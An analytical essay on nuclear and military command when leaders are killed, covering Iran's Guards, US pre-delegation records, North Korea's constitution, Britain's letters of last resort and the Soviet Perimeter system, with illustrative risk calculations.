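Eitan Charnoff, who runs a public affairs consultancy in the Gulf, argues in Modern Diplomacy that political leaders cannot steer a force towards ending a war if it was built to keep firing regardless of their instructions. He gives the hypothetical example of a president who announces a ceasefire while the Guards keep firing. The real ceasefire of 8 April went better than that, but Iran still launched 14 drones at Bahrain and Kuwait on 9 April. JINSA suspected that Tehran may not have been able to stop every unit immediately, and that it also had an incentive to let some fire continue during the talks.

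Iran had launched an average of about 125 drones a day until then, so if those 14 were most of the day's fire, the order to stop had reached nearly everyone within a day or two. Together with the pause in attacks on Qatar, this counts heavily against Charnoff's stronger claim. The problem remains, though, because a few drones can wreck a truce, and the other side cannot tell a disobedient or isolated unit from a deliberate violation. All-out fighting resumed in July. *Chaos in Iran’s chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) reported doubts about who was directing Iran's response as diplomacy and missile fire conflicted. At the end of November, Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, so by then Tehran was at least presenting the closure as something it could end.

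One remedy is to let advance authority expire after, say, 72 hours unless a higher headquarters renews it. But an enemy who knows or guesses the limit could end that authority by keeping the headquarters silent for three days. A planner could instead set a time limit only on the authority to strike other countries and let defensive powers continue indefinitely. Provincial troops could then go on resisting an invasion, while the units most likely to widen the war would have to wait for orders.

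The order to stop also has to be believable. An attacker who has just killed the high command has a strong motive to send the survivors a false ceasefire order, and Clarke suspected that the United States and Israel were already running psychological operations against the Guards. Officers trained to keep fighting after losing contact with the capital, and to distrust any messages they then receive, may also ignore a genuine order. The advance instructions should therefore name the people who can end the fighting, with substitutes in case they die.

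They should also include a standing order from the leader to ignore any command he gives while held by the enemy. Iran's commanders did not need one because Khamenei was killed rather than captured. Such an order would have given Quizquiz grounds to turn Pizarro's three soldiers away from Cuzco.

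## Granting nuclear launch authority in advance

Iran's misjudged strike on Oman injured one worker, but the same mistake with a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. Some governments have nevertheless considered pre-delegation, which authorizes named subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The United States did this secretly from the 1950s, and North Korea's constitution now lets its leader do the same.

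### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when someone gives a proper order and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that serve one aim often weaken the other. A general who can fire without hearing from the capital can retaliate after an enemy has destroyed it, but he can also fire when there has been no attack. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan said American commanders had been "asked to do the impossible", because they had to be ready at all times to destroy a vast range of Soviet targets without ever making a mistake.

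Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe a third demand, that elected civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than other arms. Pre-delegation favours "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control.

The "always" side is hard to secure because weapons are easier to protect than the people and communications that direct them. John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution argued in a 1981 article, *Nuclear Decapitation*, that command was the weakest part of the American nuclear force. The United States then had about a thousand missiles in hardened silos and dozens of missile submarines. Steinbruner estimated that fewer than a hundred well-aimed warheads, and probably as few as fifty, could damage command centres and communications so badly that nobody could coordinate the remaining forces. Surviving crews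 could still cause terrible damage in retaliation, but an attacker might hope for an uncoordinated response, and a defender who knew this would be tempted to fire early.

Leaders cannot easily solve this by fleeing to shelter. Feaver and Geers quote a Pentagon advisory board's 1978 conclusion that a president in Washington could command the forces until the missiles arrived or try to escape, "but not both". *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (Steinbruner, 1986) discusses the burdens that such forces place on decision-makers and the predictable trouble they would have in handling them.

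### Eisenhower's instructions

Most public information about American pre-delegation comes from papers that the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, spent years getting declassified. Dwight Eisenhower began with air defence, authorising commanders in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against attacking bombers. The explosions would have been mainly over the United States and Canada. In May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation covering attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

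Turning advance authority into usable instructions took until late 1959, partly because Eisenhower kept questioning the drafts. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American weapons or even expel American forces. To keep the instructions secret, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read them and certify that they had shown them to nobody.

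That December, Eisenhower asked whether a commander would decide, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to save the rest of the fleet. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, his officials assured him that the paper contained only principles and that separate instructions to each commander would cover the details.

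The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* preserves part of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, the bomber and missile force. The instructions applied when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone empowered to act for him. Commanders could retaliate only against the enemy identified as responsible. Retaliation from an ally's territory also had to comply with any agreement with that ally. Each commander had to ensure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he held it only until he could reach the president or a lawful stand-in.

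An "attack" meant a major assault that immediately threatened the security of the United States or its major forces. It did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Some examples in the drafts were much smaller. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, noticed that a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater would count. The draft also let commanders assume that unidentified attackers were Soviet or Chinese. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* asked whether a Middle Eastern country's submarine or aircraft might one day attack American forces.

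The equivalent orders for the Atlantic, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, set out when the admiral in command could assume that the United States had been attacked. He first had to try every means of communication, including some he had identified in advance, and establish that contact was impossible. Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, which may have required other evidence as well.

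The instructions would have worked badly if an enemy had captured the president alive. A commander's advance authority ended once he could communicate with the president again, and a captor could restore contact by giving the president a telephone. The commander would then have had to return the decision to a captive president. The reference to another person empowered to act helped only if someone had lawfully taken over, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment was not ratified until eight years later.

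### Who held the authority

The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command received instructions, and according to the National Security Archive (2001), the secretary of defence did too. Feaver and Geers report that as many as seven military commanders held launch authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

The number of people who might have used this authority is less certain. Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation could extend down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no further. According to the National Security Archive, the record of a December 1958 meeting shows that he insisted nobody at that level, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, should receive it without his specific approval. By 1968 the instructions to the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities also set out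 how "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable. This was sensible, but it increased the number of people who had to be trusted with the authority.

Trust mattered because technical safeguards could do little to restrain these officers. A commander who must act without Washington has to hold everything needed to give a valid order, including the codes for any locks on the weapons, so those locks do not stop him. Feaver and Geers point out that this also lets him make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him.

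Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders. Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command until 1957, gave some reason to question it that year when he told a presidential commission he would strike Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. Eisenhower's instructions required an actual attack, so they would not have covered such a strike. LeMay had moved to another post before the instructions took effect, but they were written for officers like him.

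### Johnson's revisions and the later record

John F. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, so they applied during the Cuban missile crisis. His aide McGeorge Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. Three months after the crisis, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records that McNamara nonetheless recommended an updated version of the instructions to Lyndon Johnson in March 1964, and Johnson approved it.

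*Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, which Bundy gave Johnson that September, contains the clearest account of the rules.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea only |
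| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea only |
| Nuclear attack on the US | Yes, by every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, as far as the survival of his command allows | Hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders thus had the most freedom where the explosions would be high in the air or far out at sea. Eisenhower had believed that using nuclear weapons only against military forces was a much less serious decision, and Bundy suggested that Johnson might draw this distinction in public. Johnson needed a public position because Barry Goldwater, his opponent in that year's election, had been talking about pre-delegation, and Johnson had replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons.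 Bundy told him that this was inaccurate, but Johnson never corrected it.

In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to change the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), if the president was dead or missing, the orders called for "a full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told Johnson, "This was dangerous." Under the new version, commanders could strike one country without the other, respond in a limited way to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson approved it the next day.

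Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, concludes that the old orders required an all-out nuclear strike even after a conventional attack. The notes are more ambiguous. They list the full response and the nuclear reply to conventional attack as separate points, and Bundy's 1964 summary barred attacks on the Soviet Union itself in reply to an assault on forces abroad. On any reading, though, commanders were expected to strike China in response to a Soviet attack. The 1959 instructions to Strategic Air Command had limited retaliation to the enemy responsible. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the war plan changed in 1960, when the first joint plan targeted the whole communist bloc together. Later plans allowed a president to spare particular countries, but apparently nobody had told the commanders how to do this if there was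 no president to give the order.

Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned to revoke some or all of its pre-delegation arrangements in 1976. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Brookings, found evidence that they continued until at least the late 1980s. Both could be right if the revocation was partial or a later president reversed it. It is not publicly known whether any American officer holds such authority today.

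### Putting the trade-off into numbers

Feaver and Geers make a good case for pre-delegation over the alternatives they consider. Pre-delegation costs almost nothing, while communications that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive. It also leaves legal authority with the president. Succession may be too slow, and few people in the line of succession know the war plans. If command passed automatically from one surviving officer to the next, several people could each believe they were in charge as communication links broke and were restored.

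That still leaves the question of whether to delegate at all. Delegation pays if

(p₀ − p₁) × A > m × M

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a disarming attack without delegation, p₁ is the chance with delegation, and A is the harm such an attack would do. Delegation adds m to the yearly chance that someone will use a weapon by mistake or without authority, and M is the harm that use would do.

Take an invented case with ten holders, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the authority in any year. If their errors are independent,

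m = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent a year.

If delegation creates a 0.1 per cent chance of misuse each year, the chance of at least one misuse over thirty years is about 3 per cent. If a misuse would do as much harm as a disarming attack, delegation has to cut the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, for example from 0.3 per cent to less than 0.2. If a misuse would do half as much harm, a cut of more than 0.05 points is enough.

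The left side depends on what the enemy believes. An attacker who doesn't know about the delegation will not be deterred by it, and the United States kept its own delegation so secret that Burr knows of no published reference to it before the early 1980s. Soviet planners may have guessed, since LeMay's successor told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. But a president who publicly denies having delegated anything accepts the full risk of misuse for only part of the benefit. Secret delegation can still make retaliation possible after deterrence has failed, but that is worth much less than preventing the attack. Disclosing too much detail, however, would help an enemy defeat the system.

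The type of weapon affects M. Feaver and Geers think the case for granting launch authority in advance is much stronger for air defence weapons, which must be fired within minutes and would not explode on enemy soil. Bundy's table follows the same reasoning.

The example's weakest assumption is that the holders' errors are independent. The holders read the same instructions and rely on the same warning systems, and they may lose contact with the president at the same moment. Suppose that, besides the individual risks, a convincing false alarm has a 1 in 500 chance each year of reaching all ten holders, and that each then has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly acting on it. The chance that at least one acts during the alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, which adds about 0.13 percentage points to the annual risk.

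| Ten holders | At least one misuse in a year | Two or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, 1 in 10,000 each | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 2.2 million |
| Same individual risk, but all err together or not at all | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Independent errors plus a shared false alarm | about 1 in 430 | about 1 in 1,900 |

Linked errors can make misuse less likely. If all ten officers err together, misuse occurs a tenth as often as when they err separately, but ten officers act instead of one. Washington might persuade Moscow that a single explosion was a crime or an accident, but it would have little hope of explaining several at once, so M rises steeply.

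The third row seems closest to the real danger. On 24 November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost its lines to the air defence headquarters and to an early-warning radar in Greenland at the same moment, and it ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The lines were supposed to be separate, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where equipment had overheated. A commander told to treat dead lines as evidence of attack would have had some of that evidence, though a bomber flying near the radar soon confirmed that the radar was intact.

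Reducing the number of holders from ten to five halves the independent risk but cuts the contribution of a shared alarm only from 0.13 to 0.08 points. A better safeguard against a shared alarm is to require evidence that does not travel over the same lines, such as a confirmed nuclear explosion on home soil. Eisenhower wanted something like this, insisting that a commander should know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred on the continental United States.

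A government could also delegate launch authority only in a crisis, so that nobody holds it in ordinary years. Arceneaux, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argues that delegating early in a crisis is itself destabilizing. The formula suggests one reason why. The shared false alarm is most convincing when everyone already expects an attack, so the government would be delegating authority just when m was highest.

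### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea has more reason than most states to fear for its leader, and it has publicly said how it would respond to an attack on him. A law of September 2022 provides that if a hostile attack endangers the command system for its nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The law refers to an operational plan decided in advance, which suggests that officers following standing orders would launch the strike, rather than a machine, though nobody outside the country can be sure.

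North Korea's revised constitution uses weaker language. Parliament amended it in March 2026, and South Korea released a copy in May. North Korea published the text itself in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*), and it matched South Korea's copy (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). The 2023 version had simply made Kim Jong Un the commander of all the armed forces. Article 89 now adds that he has authority over the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top government body. Under the article, he "may also delegate" to the Nuclear Forces Command the authority to use them (translation in Institute for the Study of War, *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture*).

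The *Quick Take* from 38 North, a Washington research programme on North Korea, interprets this article as permission to delegate a counterstrike. According to the piece, the article very probably changes nothing in practice and only makes existing war plans public, since the 2022 law already provided for devolved authority.

Several newspapers gave a more dramatic account. The International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a new constitutional "dead hand", a term usually applied to Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order after the leadership's death. It cited an "updated" Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, but the sentence it quoted about an automatic strike dates from 2022. The reports seem to have combined the old law, which uses "shall", with the new constitution, which uses "may", and presented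 the result as a new duty to retaliate.

Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, said in The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* that this may already have been policy, and that the killing of Iran's leaders was the "wake-up call" that gave it new emphasis. The timing fits, because North Korea's parliament met about three weeks after the strike on Tehran. However, 38 North thinks the published text combines amendments from several sessions since 2021, so the delegation clause may be older than the war, and the 2022 law was passed before the war began.

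The difference between "may" and "shall" affects how the system would fail. If Kim must personally delegate, a surprise attack like the one on Khamenei could kill him before he does. The clause protects him only if he has already signed something, or if the 2022 law still operates on its own. An automatic rule avoids this problem, but it could start a nuclear war if a conventional strike on a radar or bunker were misread. Because both texts are public, an enemy can't be sure which applies, and that may suit Kim.

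Kim's arsenal makes the problem larger. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough new material each year for 7 to 18 more, and describes exercises that simulate tactical nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases. Short-range weapons meant for use early in a battle are hard to control from one bunker. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that states with vulnerable command systems may feel compelled to take steps that lead to accidental or unauthorised war, and it considers this more dangerous abroad than in the United States. In the formula, Kim has a high p₀ to reduce, but m is probably high as well, and he must also worry that an officer who can launch without him no longer needs him.

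### Keeping the decision with one leader

In the United States today, only the president may order a nuclear launch. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that sole authority was meant partly to keep rogue commanders and mistakes in the field from starting a nuclear war. It also makes clear who can give a valid order. Some proposals would require cabinet members or congressional leaders to agree to a launch. CSIS records the objection that this could delay a response to an imminent attack and make allies and enemies doubt that the response would come.

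The historical record gives some support to the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty* found that most presidents were horrified by the war plans they inherited and tried to avoid nuclear use, although many made nuclear threats. But past presidents are a small sample, and each was free to ignore his advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, and repeats a report that Bill Clinton lost his authorisation codes for months.

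Blair argued until his death in 2020 that sole authority and vulnerable command centres make each other worse. If an attack might kill the president and cut communications, the military has a strong reason to seek a decision before the first warhead lands. The president could then have only five or six minutes to decide, using data from sensors that have been wrong before. Deciding this early reduces the need for pre-delegation, but it shifts the danger of acting on a false alarm from the generals to the president.

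Blair wanted to remove the pressure to launch in a hurry. The United States would keep a small force that could survive an attack, built around five new missile submarines with forty bombers in reserve, and would retire its silo-based missiles, which it has to use quickly or lose. It would strengthen the command system before buying any weapon. In the formula, this lowers the chance of a disarming attack without adding anybody who could launch by mistake. Feaver and Geers would answer that no affordable network can survive every attack, but Blair's plan doesn't need one that does, because submarines can wait days for an order that silo crews would need in minutes.

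James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a smaller change. Winnefeld (2019) argued that a president under attack should have the option of a delayed response, rather than having to choose between launching at once and perhaps never launching. The president could order retaliation that officers would carry out only after confirming nuclear explosions on American soil. This would in effect pre-delegate launch authority for a few hours, in response to an attack the president already knew about. At least one headquarters would still have to outlast the president, which would be much harder to arrange for a country as small as North Korea, with no dependable force of missile submarines.

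## Leaving orders for a destroyed government

A missile submarine can wait days for an order, but someone must be alive to send it. Britain and the Soviet Union both prepared for an attack that left no one to do so. A British prime minister decides in advance what the submarines should do and leaves the instructions aboard each one in a sealed letter of last resort. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which could pass the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker if an attack left the leadership unable to give orders.

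### What the prime minister writes

Britain keeps one of its four missile submarines on patrol at all times, with its missiles untargeted and several days' notice to fire. Only the prime minister may order a launch. In a crisis the prime minister can also name nuclear deputies, who may take the decision if he or she dies. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) is the fullest public account by an insider. John Gower, a retired rear admiral, was once the Ministry of Defence's senior policy officer for nuclear command, but he kept to published information.

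Soon after a prime minister takes office, Cabinet Office staff explain the available choices, and the prime minister then writes to the commander of each submarine. In July 2024, the Jersey Evening Post's *‘Grim briefings’ on nuclear option await Starmer on first day as PM* reported that the cabinet secretary and the head of the armed forces would tell Keir Starmer in a secure room what a Trident missile can do, then leave him alone to write four identical letters by hand. Some prime ministers take longer than a day to finish. Robin Butler, who briefed John Major and Tony Blair as cabinet secretary, recalled that both took time to think it over, possibly at the prime minister's country house.

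The letters go to the naval base at Faslane, in Scotland. The London Economic reported that each one is kept in a submarine's control room, in a safe inside another safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

British missiles have no locks that need a code from London. Gower attributes this to the last-resort policy, since a code kept in London could be lost along with the government. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch. The crew is the main protection against misuse. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a post on a naval history blog, points out that several officers must cooperate to launch and that other sailors would probably interfere if they had not seen a proper order.

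### Official facts and Whitehall folklore

The government kept all this secret until 2008, when the Cabinet Office helped the BBC make a radio documentary, *The Human Button*. In 2015, replying to a freedom of information request, the Ministry of Defence confirmed that the letters exist and that it keeps each one only until a new one replaces it. In July 2026 the journalist Pashby asked the ministry which options a prime minister has. It replied that it held nothing on the subject and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

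The famous list of options is not official. It comes largely from Peter Hennessy, a historian of British government with very good contacts in it, who gives four: retaliate, do not retaliate, place the submarine under an ally's command (usually the United States or Australia), or let the captain decide. Pollock, in *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack*, cites a slightly different, older list from a 2002 review of books by Hennessy and the former intelligence official Percy Cradock. Its options are to join the Americans, sail to Australia, destroy Moscow or use one's own judgement, but not to hold fire. The Guardian printed much the same version in 2016. The Cabinet Office briefing may have changed, or one of the lists may have lost an item in retelling. A prime minister could presumably also write a different order.

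Almost nobody who has written a letter has discussed it. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told an interviewer that he would have retaliated if he had felt it necessary. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, never became prime minister and so never wrote a letter, but he said he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed the country. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) adds that he had to hide this during exercises to keep his job.

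Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* reports that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown all told the BBC they had ruled out nuclear strikes on civilian targets. That would be a remarkable disclosure, and it conflicts with Naval Gazing, where a search for such statements found only Callaghan's. The claim is too weak to rely on without the interview itself.

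### The checks before opening a letter

The best evidence about when a commander may open the letter is a government brief from the 1980s, quoted at length in *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a post on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line. The *Letters of last resort* page on Kris Yotam's wiki lists what appears to be the same brief, dated 26 May 1983, two weeks before a general election. Officials wrote it for whoever might replace Margaret Thatcher.

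Each submarine then carried two envelopes. The commander opened the first if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained instructions from the head of the fleet, which set further conditions for opening the second envelope, where the prime minister's orders were. Those conditions have never become public. The Downing Street file on nuclear release procedures for 1982–83 is also still closed, as the catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/980* shows. Gower says only that the current procedure has many stages and takes a considerable time.

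The most famous check comes from Hennessy, who wrote in a passage printed by The Independent that a commander would finally tune in to *Today*, the morning news programme on BBC Radio 4, and would open the orders if it had been missing for "a highly secret number of days". This check has some logic. The BBC doesn't use the navy's transmitters, so a fault at a naval station would not take *Today* off the air. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut silenced Radio 4 for 15 minutes. If the real test lasts for days, so short a silence should not have caused an alert, and the story is probably wrong or describes something much milder.

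The BBC closed Radio 4's long-wave service, the station's longest-range signal, in the summer of 2026. Naval Gazing guesses that satellite internet had replaced it as a check.

All these checks depend on listening, because the captain cannot call Northwood, the naval headquarters near London, to ask whether anyone is there. Gower writes that a missile submarine on patrol would transmit only if it could no longer be relied on to carry out its mission, since a transmission could reveal its position.

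The procedure suits a country that has been wiped out better than one that has lost only its government. A reader of the blog Naval Gazing argued that a few weapons on London and the main bases could kill everyone entitled to make a nuclear decision while most of the population survived. The blog's author replied that the submarine would still hear plenty of radio traffic and should contact the surviving authorities. The reader objected that somebody in Torquay calling Exeter to ask what happened to Plymouth has no authority over nuclear weapons. The reader's argument is stronger, because without a legal line of succession the survivors might need days to agree on a prime minister, and the captain would have to decide whether to believe the announcement. A prime minister could deal with this case in the letter, for instance by telling the captain how long to wait for a new government.

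### When the prime minister changes

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Frayer, 2026, *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister*, NPR). Starmer's letters did not lapse immediately, because the old instructions stay in force until new ones are aboard, and nobody can replace a letter on a submarine hidden in the Atlantic. In 1997, Blair was annoyed to learn that a submarine that had sailed shortly before he took office was carrying Major's letter.

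The gap has grown since then. *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?* (Brixey-Williams, 2024) reports that patrols used to last three months at most but have stretched to as long as six, because of slow repairs and reported difficulty in finding crew. A submarine that left just before Burnham's appointment could carry Starmer's orders until January 2027. Liz Truss, who was prime minister for 50 days in 2022, may never have had a letter at sea, because patrols that year lasted around 130 days.

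The effect is limited because a living prime minister can send orders as usual. A signal could presumably also tell the captain to ignore the old letter, though accounts of the procedure do not mention one. But if an attack had killed Burnham and his deputies in August, a man who had resigned in July might have decided how Britain responded.

### Whether the letters deserve their reputation

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter much less than the press supposes, because too much else has to fail first. In the Cold War plans, the prime minister would stay in Whitehall during a crisis with one nuclear deputy at hand, and a second deputy would go to Northwood. Groups of ministers and officials, code-named PEBBLE, could disperse around the country, each forming the core of a new central government. If London was destroyed, the senior surviving minister would take control of the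 submarines.

The 1980s brief also shows why Britain delegated authority over bombers but not submarines. The head of the air force's Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had actually exploded in Britain and he could not reach a political leader. Bombers have to take off to survive and soon run out of fuel, so somebody must decide quickly. According to the brief, the head of the fleet did not need the same power because an enemy could not find his submarines.

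This makes a letter a poor guide to how Britain would have fought a nuclear war, and the blog is probably right that an attack severe enough to need one would follow weeks of visible tension. British intelligence also judged a surprise attack unlikely in the 1960s. But most of the other layers depended on those weeks of tension too. Prime ministers formally appointed deputies only when tension was rising, and the members of the PEBBLE groups did not know in peacetime that they had been chosen. In a true surprise attack, Britain would have had little besides the letters. They take little effort to prepare and cover an unlikely case that would otherwise be left open. The brief gives roughly this justification, arguing that the deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances if the Russians discovered that Britain had made no provision for such a case.

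### How Perimeter worked

Many Soviet missiles were in fixed silos, and an American strike might have destroyed the command posts and cables that controlled them. The Soviet answer was a system called Perimeter, which the military tested in November 1984 and put on duty in January 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on accounts from Soviet participants.

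Perimeter could not start a launch unless the leadership had first activated it in a crisis. Activation amounted to conditional permission to retaliate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises the next steps. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership. If it did not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.

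The duty crew would then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they flew across the country. A high-flying rocket can reach receivers across thousands of kilometres without using the masts and cables the enemy has bombed. The United States also kept radio-carrying rockets until 1991, but only to relay orders from an American commander.

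### How automatic was it?

Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who campaigned against hasty launches, brought the system to wide attention in The New York Times in October 1993. He called it a doomsday machine and stressed how little human involvement it needed once the leadership had switched it on. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, replied in the same newspaper a few months later that people remained in control and the system had several safeguards. Hoffman's later account mostly supports Yarynich. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, in which a computer would give the order, but the leadership chose one with a human crew.

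Some of this dispute is about which stage of the process to look at. The sensors worked by themselves, and Blair believed that the rockets' signals could fire missiles in their silos without help from the local crews. The officers in the bunker acted between these two stages, and it is harder to say whether they made a decision or only carried one out. They were supposed to launch if the leadership had activated the system, nuclear explosions had occurred and communications were dead. An officer who refused would have been disobeying orders, but nobody would have been left to punish him. Schwartz and Horowitz's term "semiautonomous" seems fair, although they go further in their abstract and say that the Soviet Union deployed an automated launch system.

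Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made the world safer. With it switched on, a leader who received an uncertain warning of incoming missiles could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. Yarynich had helped to build such systems and may have been inclined to defend them, but his argument is sound provided that the leader trusts the system more than he fears it and remembers to switch it off afterwards.

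Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, and Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that the system had been improved. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during an online quarrel, and Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines. Such remarks are meant partly to frighten, and they reveal very little about how the present version works or how much its crew decides.

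### Counting independent checks

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write that a Soviet strike would otherwise have been "almost certain", but offer no evidence for this. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order one. Their claim is easier to defend, since several people stood between him and a launch.

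Perimeter was not yet on duty, and the alarm would not have met its conditions anyway, because nothing had exploded. Requiring several different signs, as Perimeter did, should be a stronger safeguard than relying on one, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be false for the same reason.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system acts only if three checks all indicate an attack, and that each check is wrong once in every 100 times when there is no attack. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong together is

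0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that all three checks take their information from one source. When it is wrong they are all wrong, and the chance of a false trigger is back to one in 100. Most real systems fall somewhere between. If s is the share of each check's errors that comes from a common cause, the chance of a false trigger is roughly

s × 0.01 + [(1 − s) × 0.01]³.

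| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance that all three checks are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the checks share even one error in a hundred, the system is about a hundred times more likely to trigger falsely than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would barely help.

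The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on when it comes. Suppose that in normal times one unexplained silence in a million means a government has been destroyed, and that each check is right 99 times in 100, whether or not there has been an attack. If three independent checks are all positive, the chance of a real attack is still only about even. If all three checks share a tenth of their errors, it falls to about one in 1,000. In a severe crisis, one silence in 100 might be real, and the same three results would make an attack about 91 per cent likely even with the shared errors. This is a good reason for letting Perimeter act only after the leadership has activated it. But jamming, sabotage and military exercises are also most likely to cause a harmless silence during a crisis, so errors may become more common too.

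Extra checks increase the risk of failing to respond to a real attack, which is the other side of the always/never dilemma. If each of three checks independently misses 1 in 100 real attacks, requiring all three to confirm an attack will leave about 3 per cent of real attacks unanswered (1 − 0.99³).

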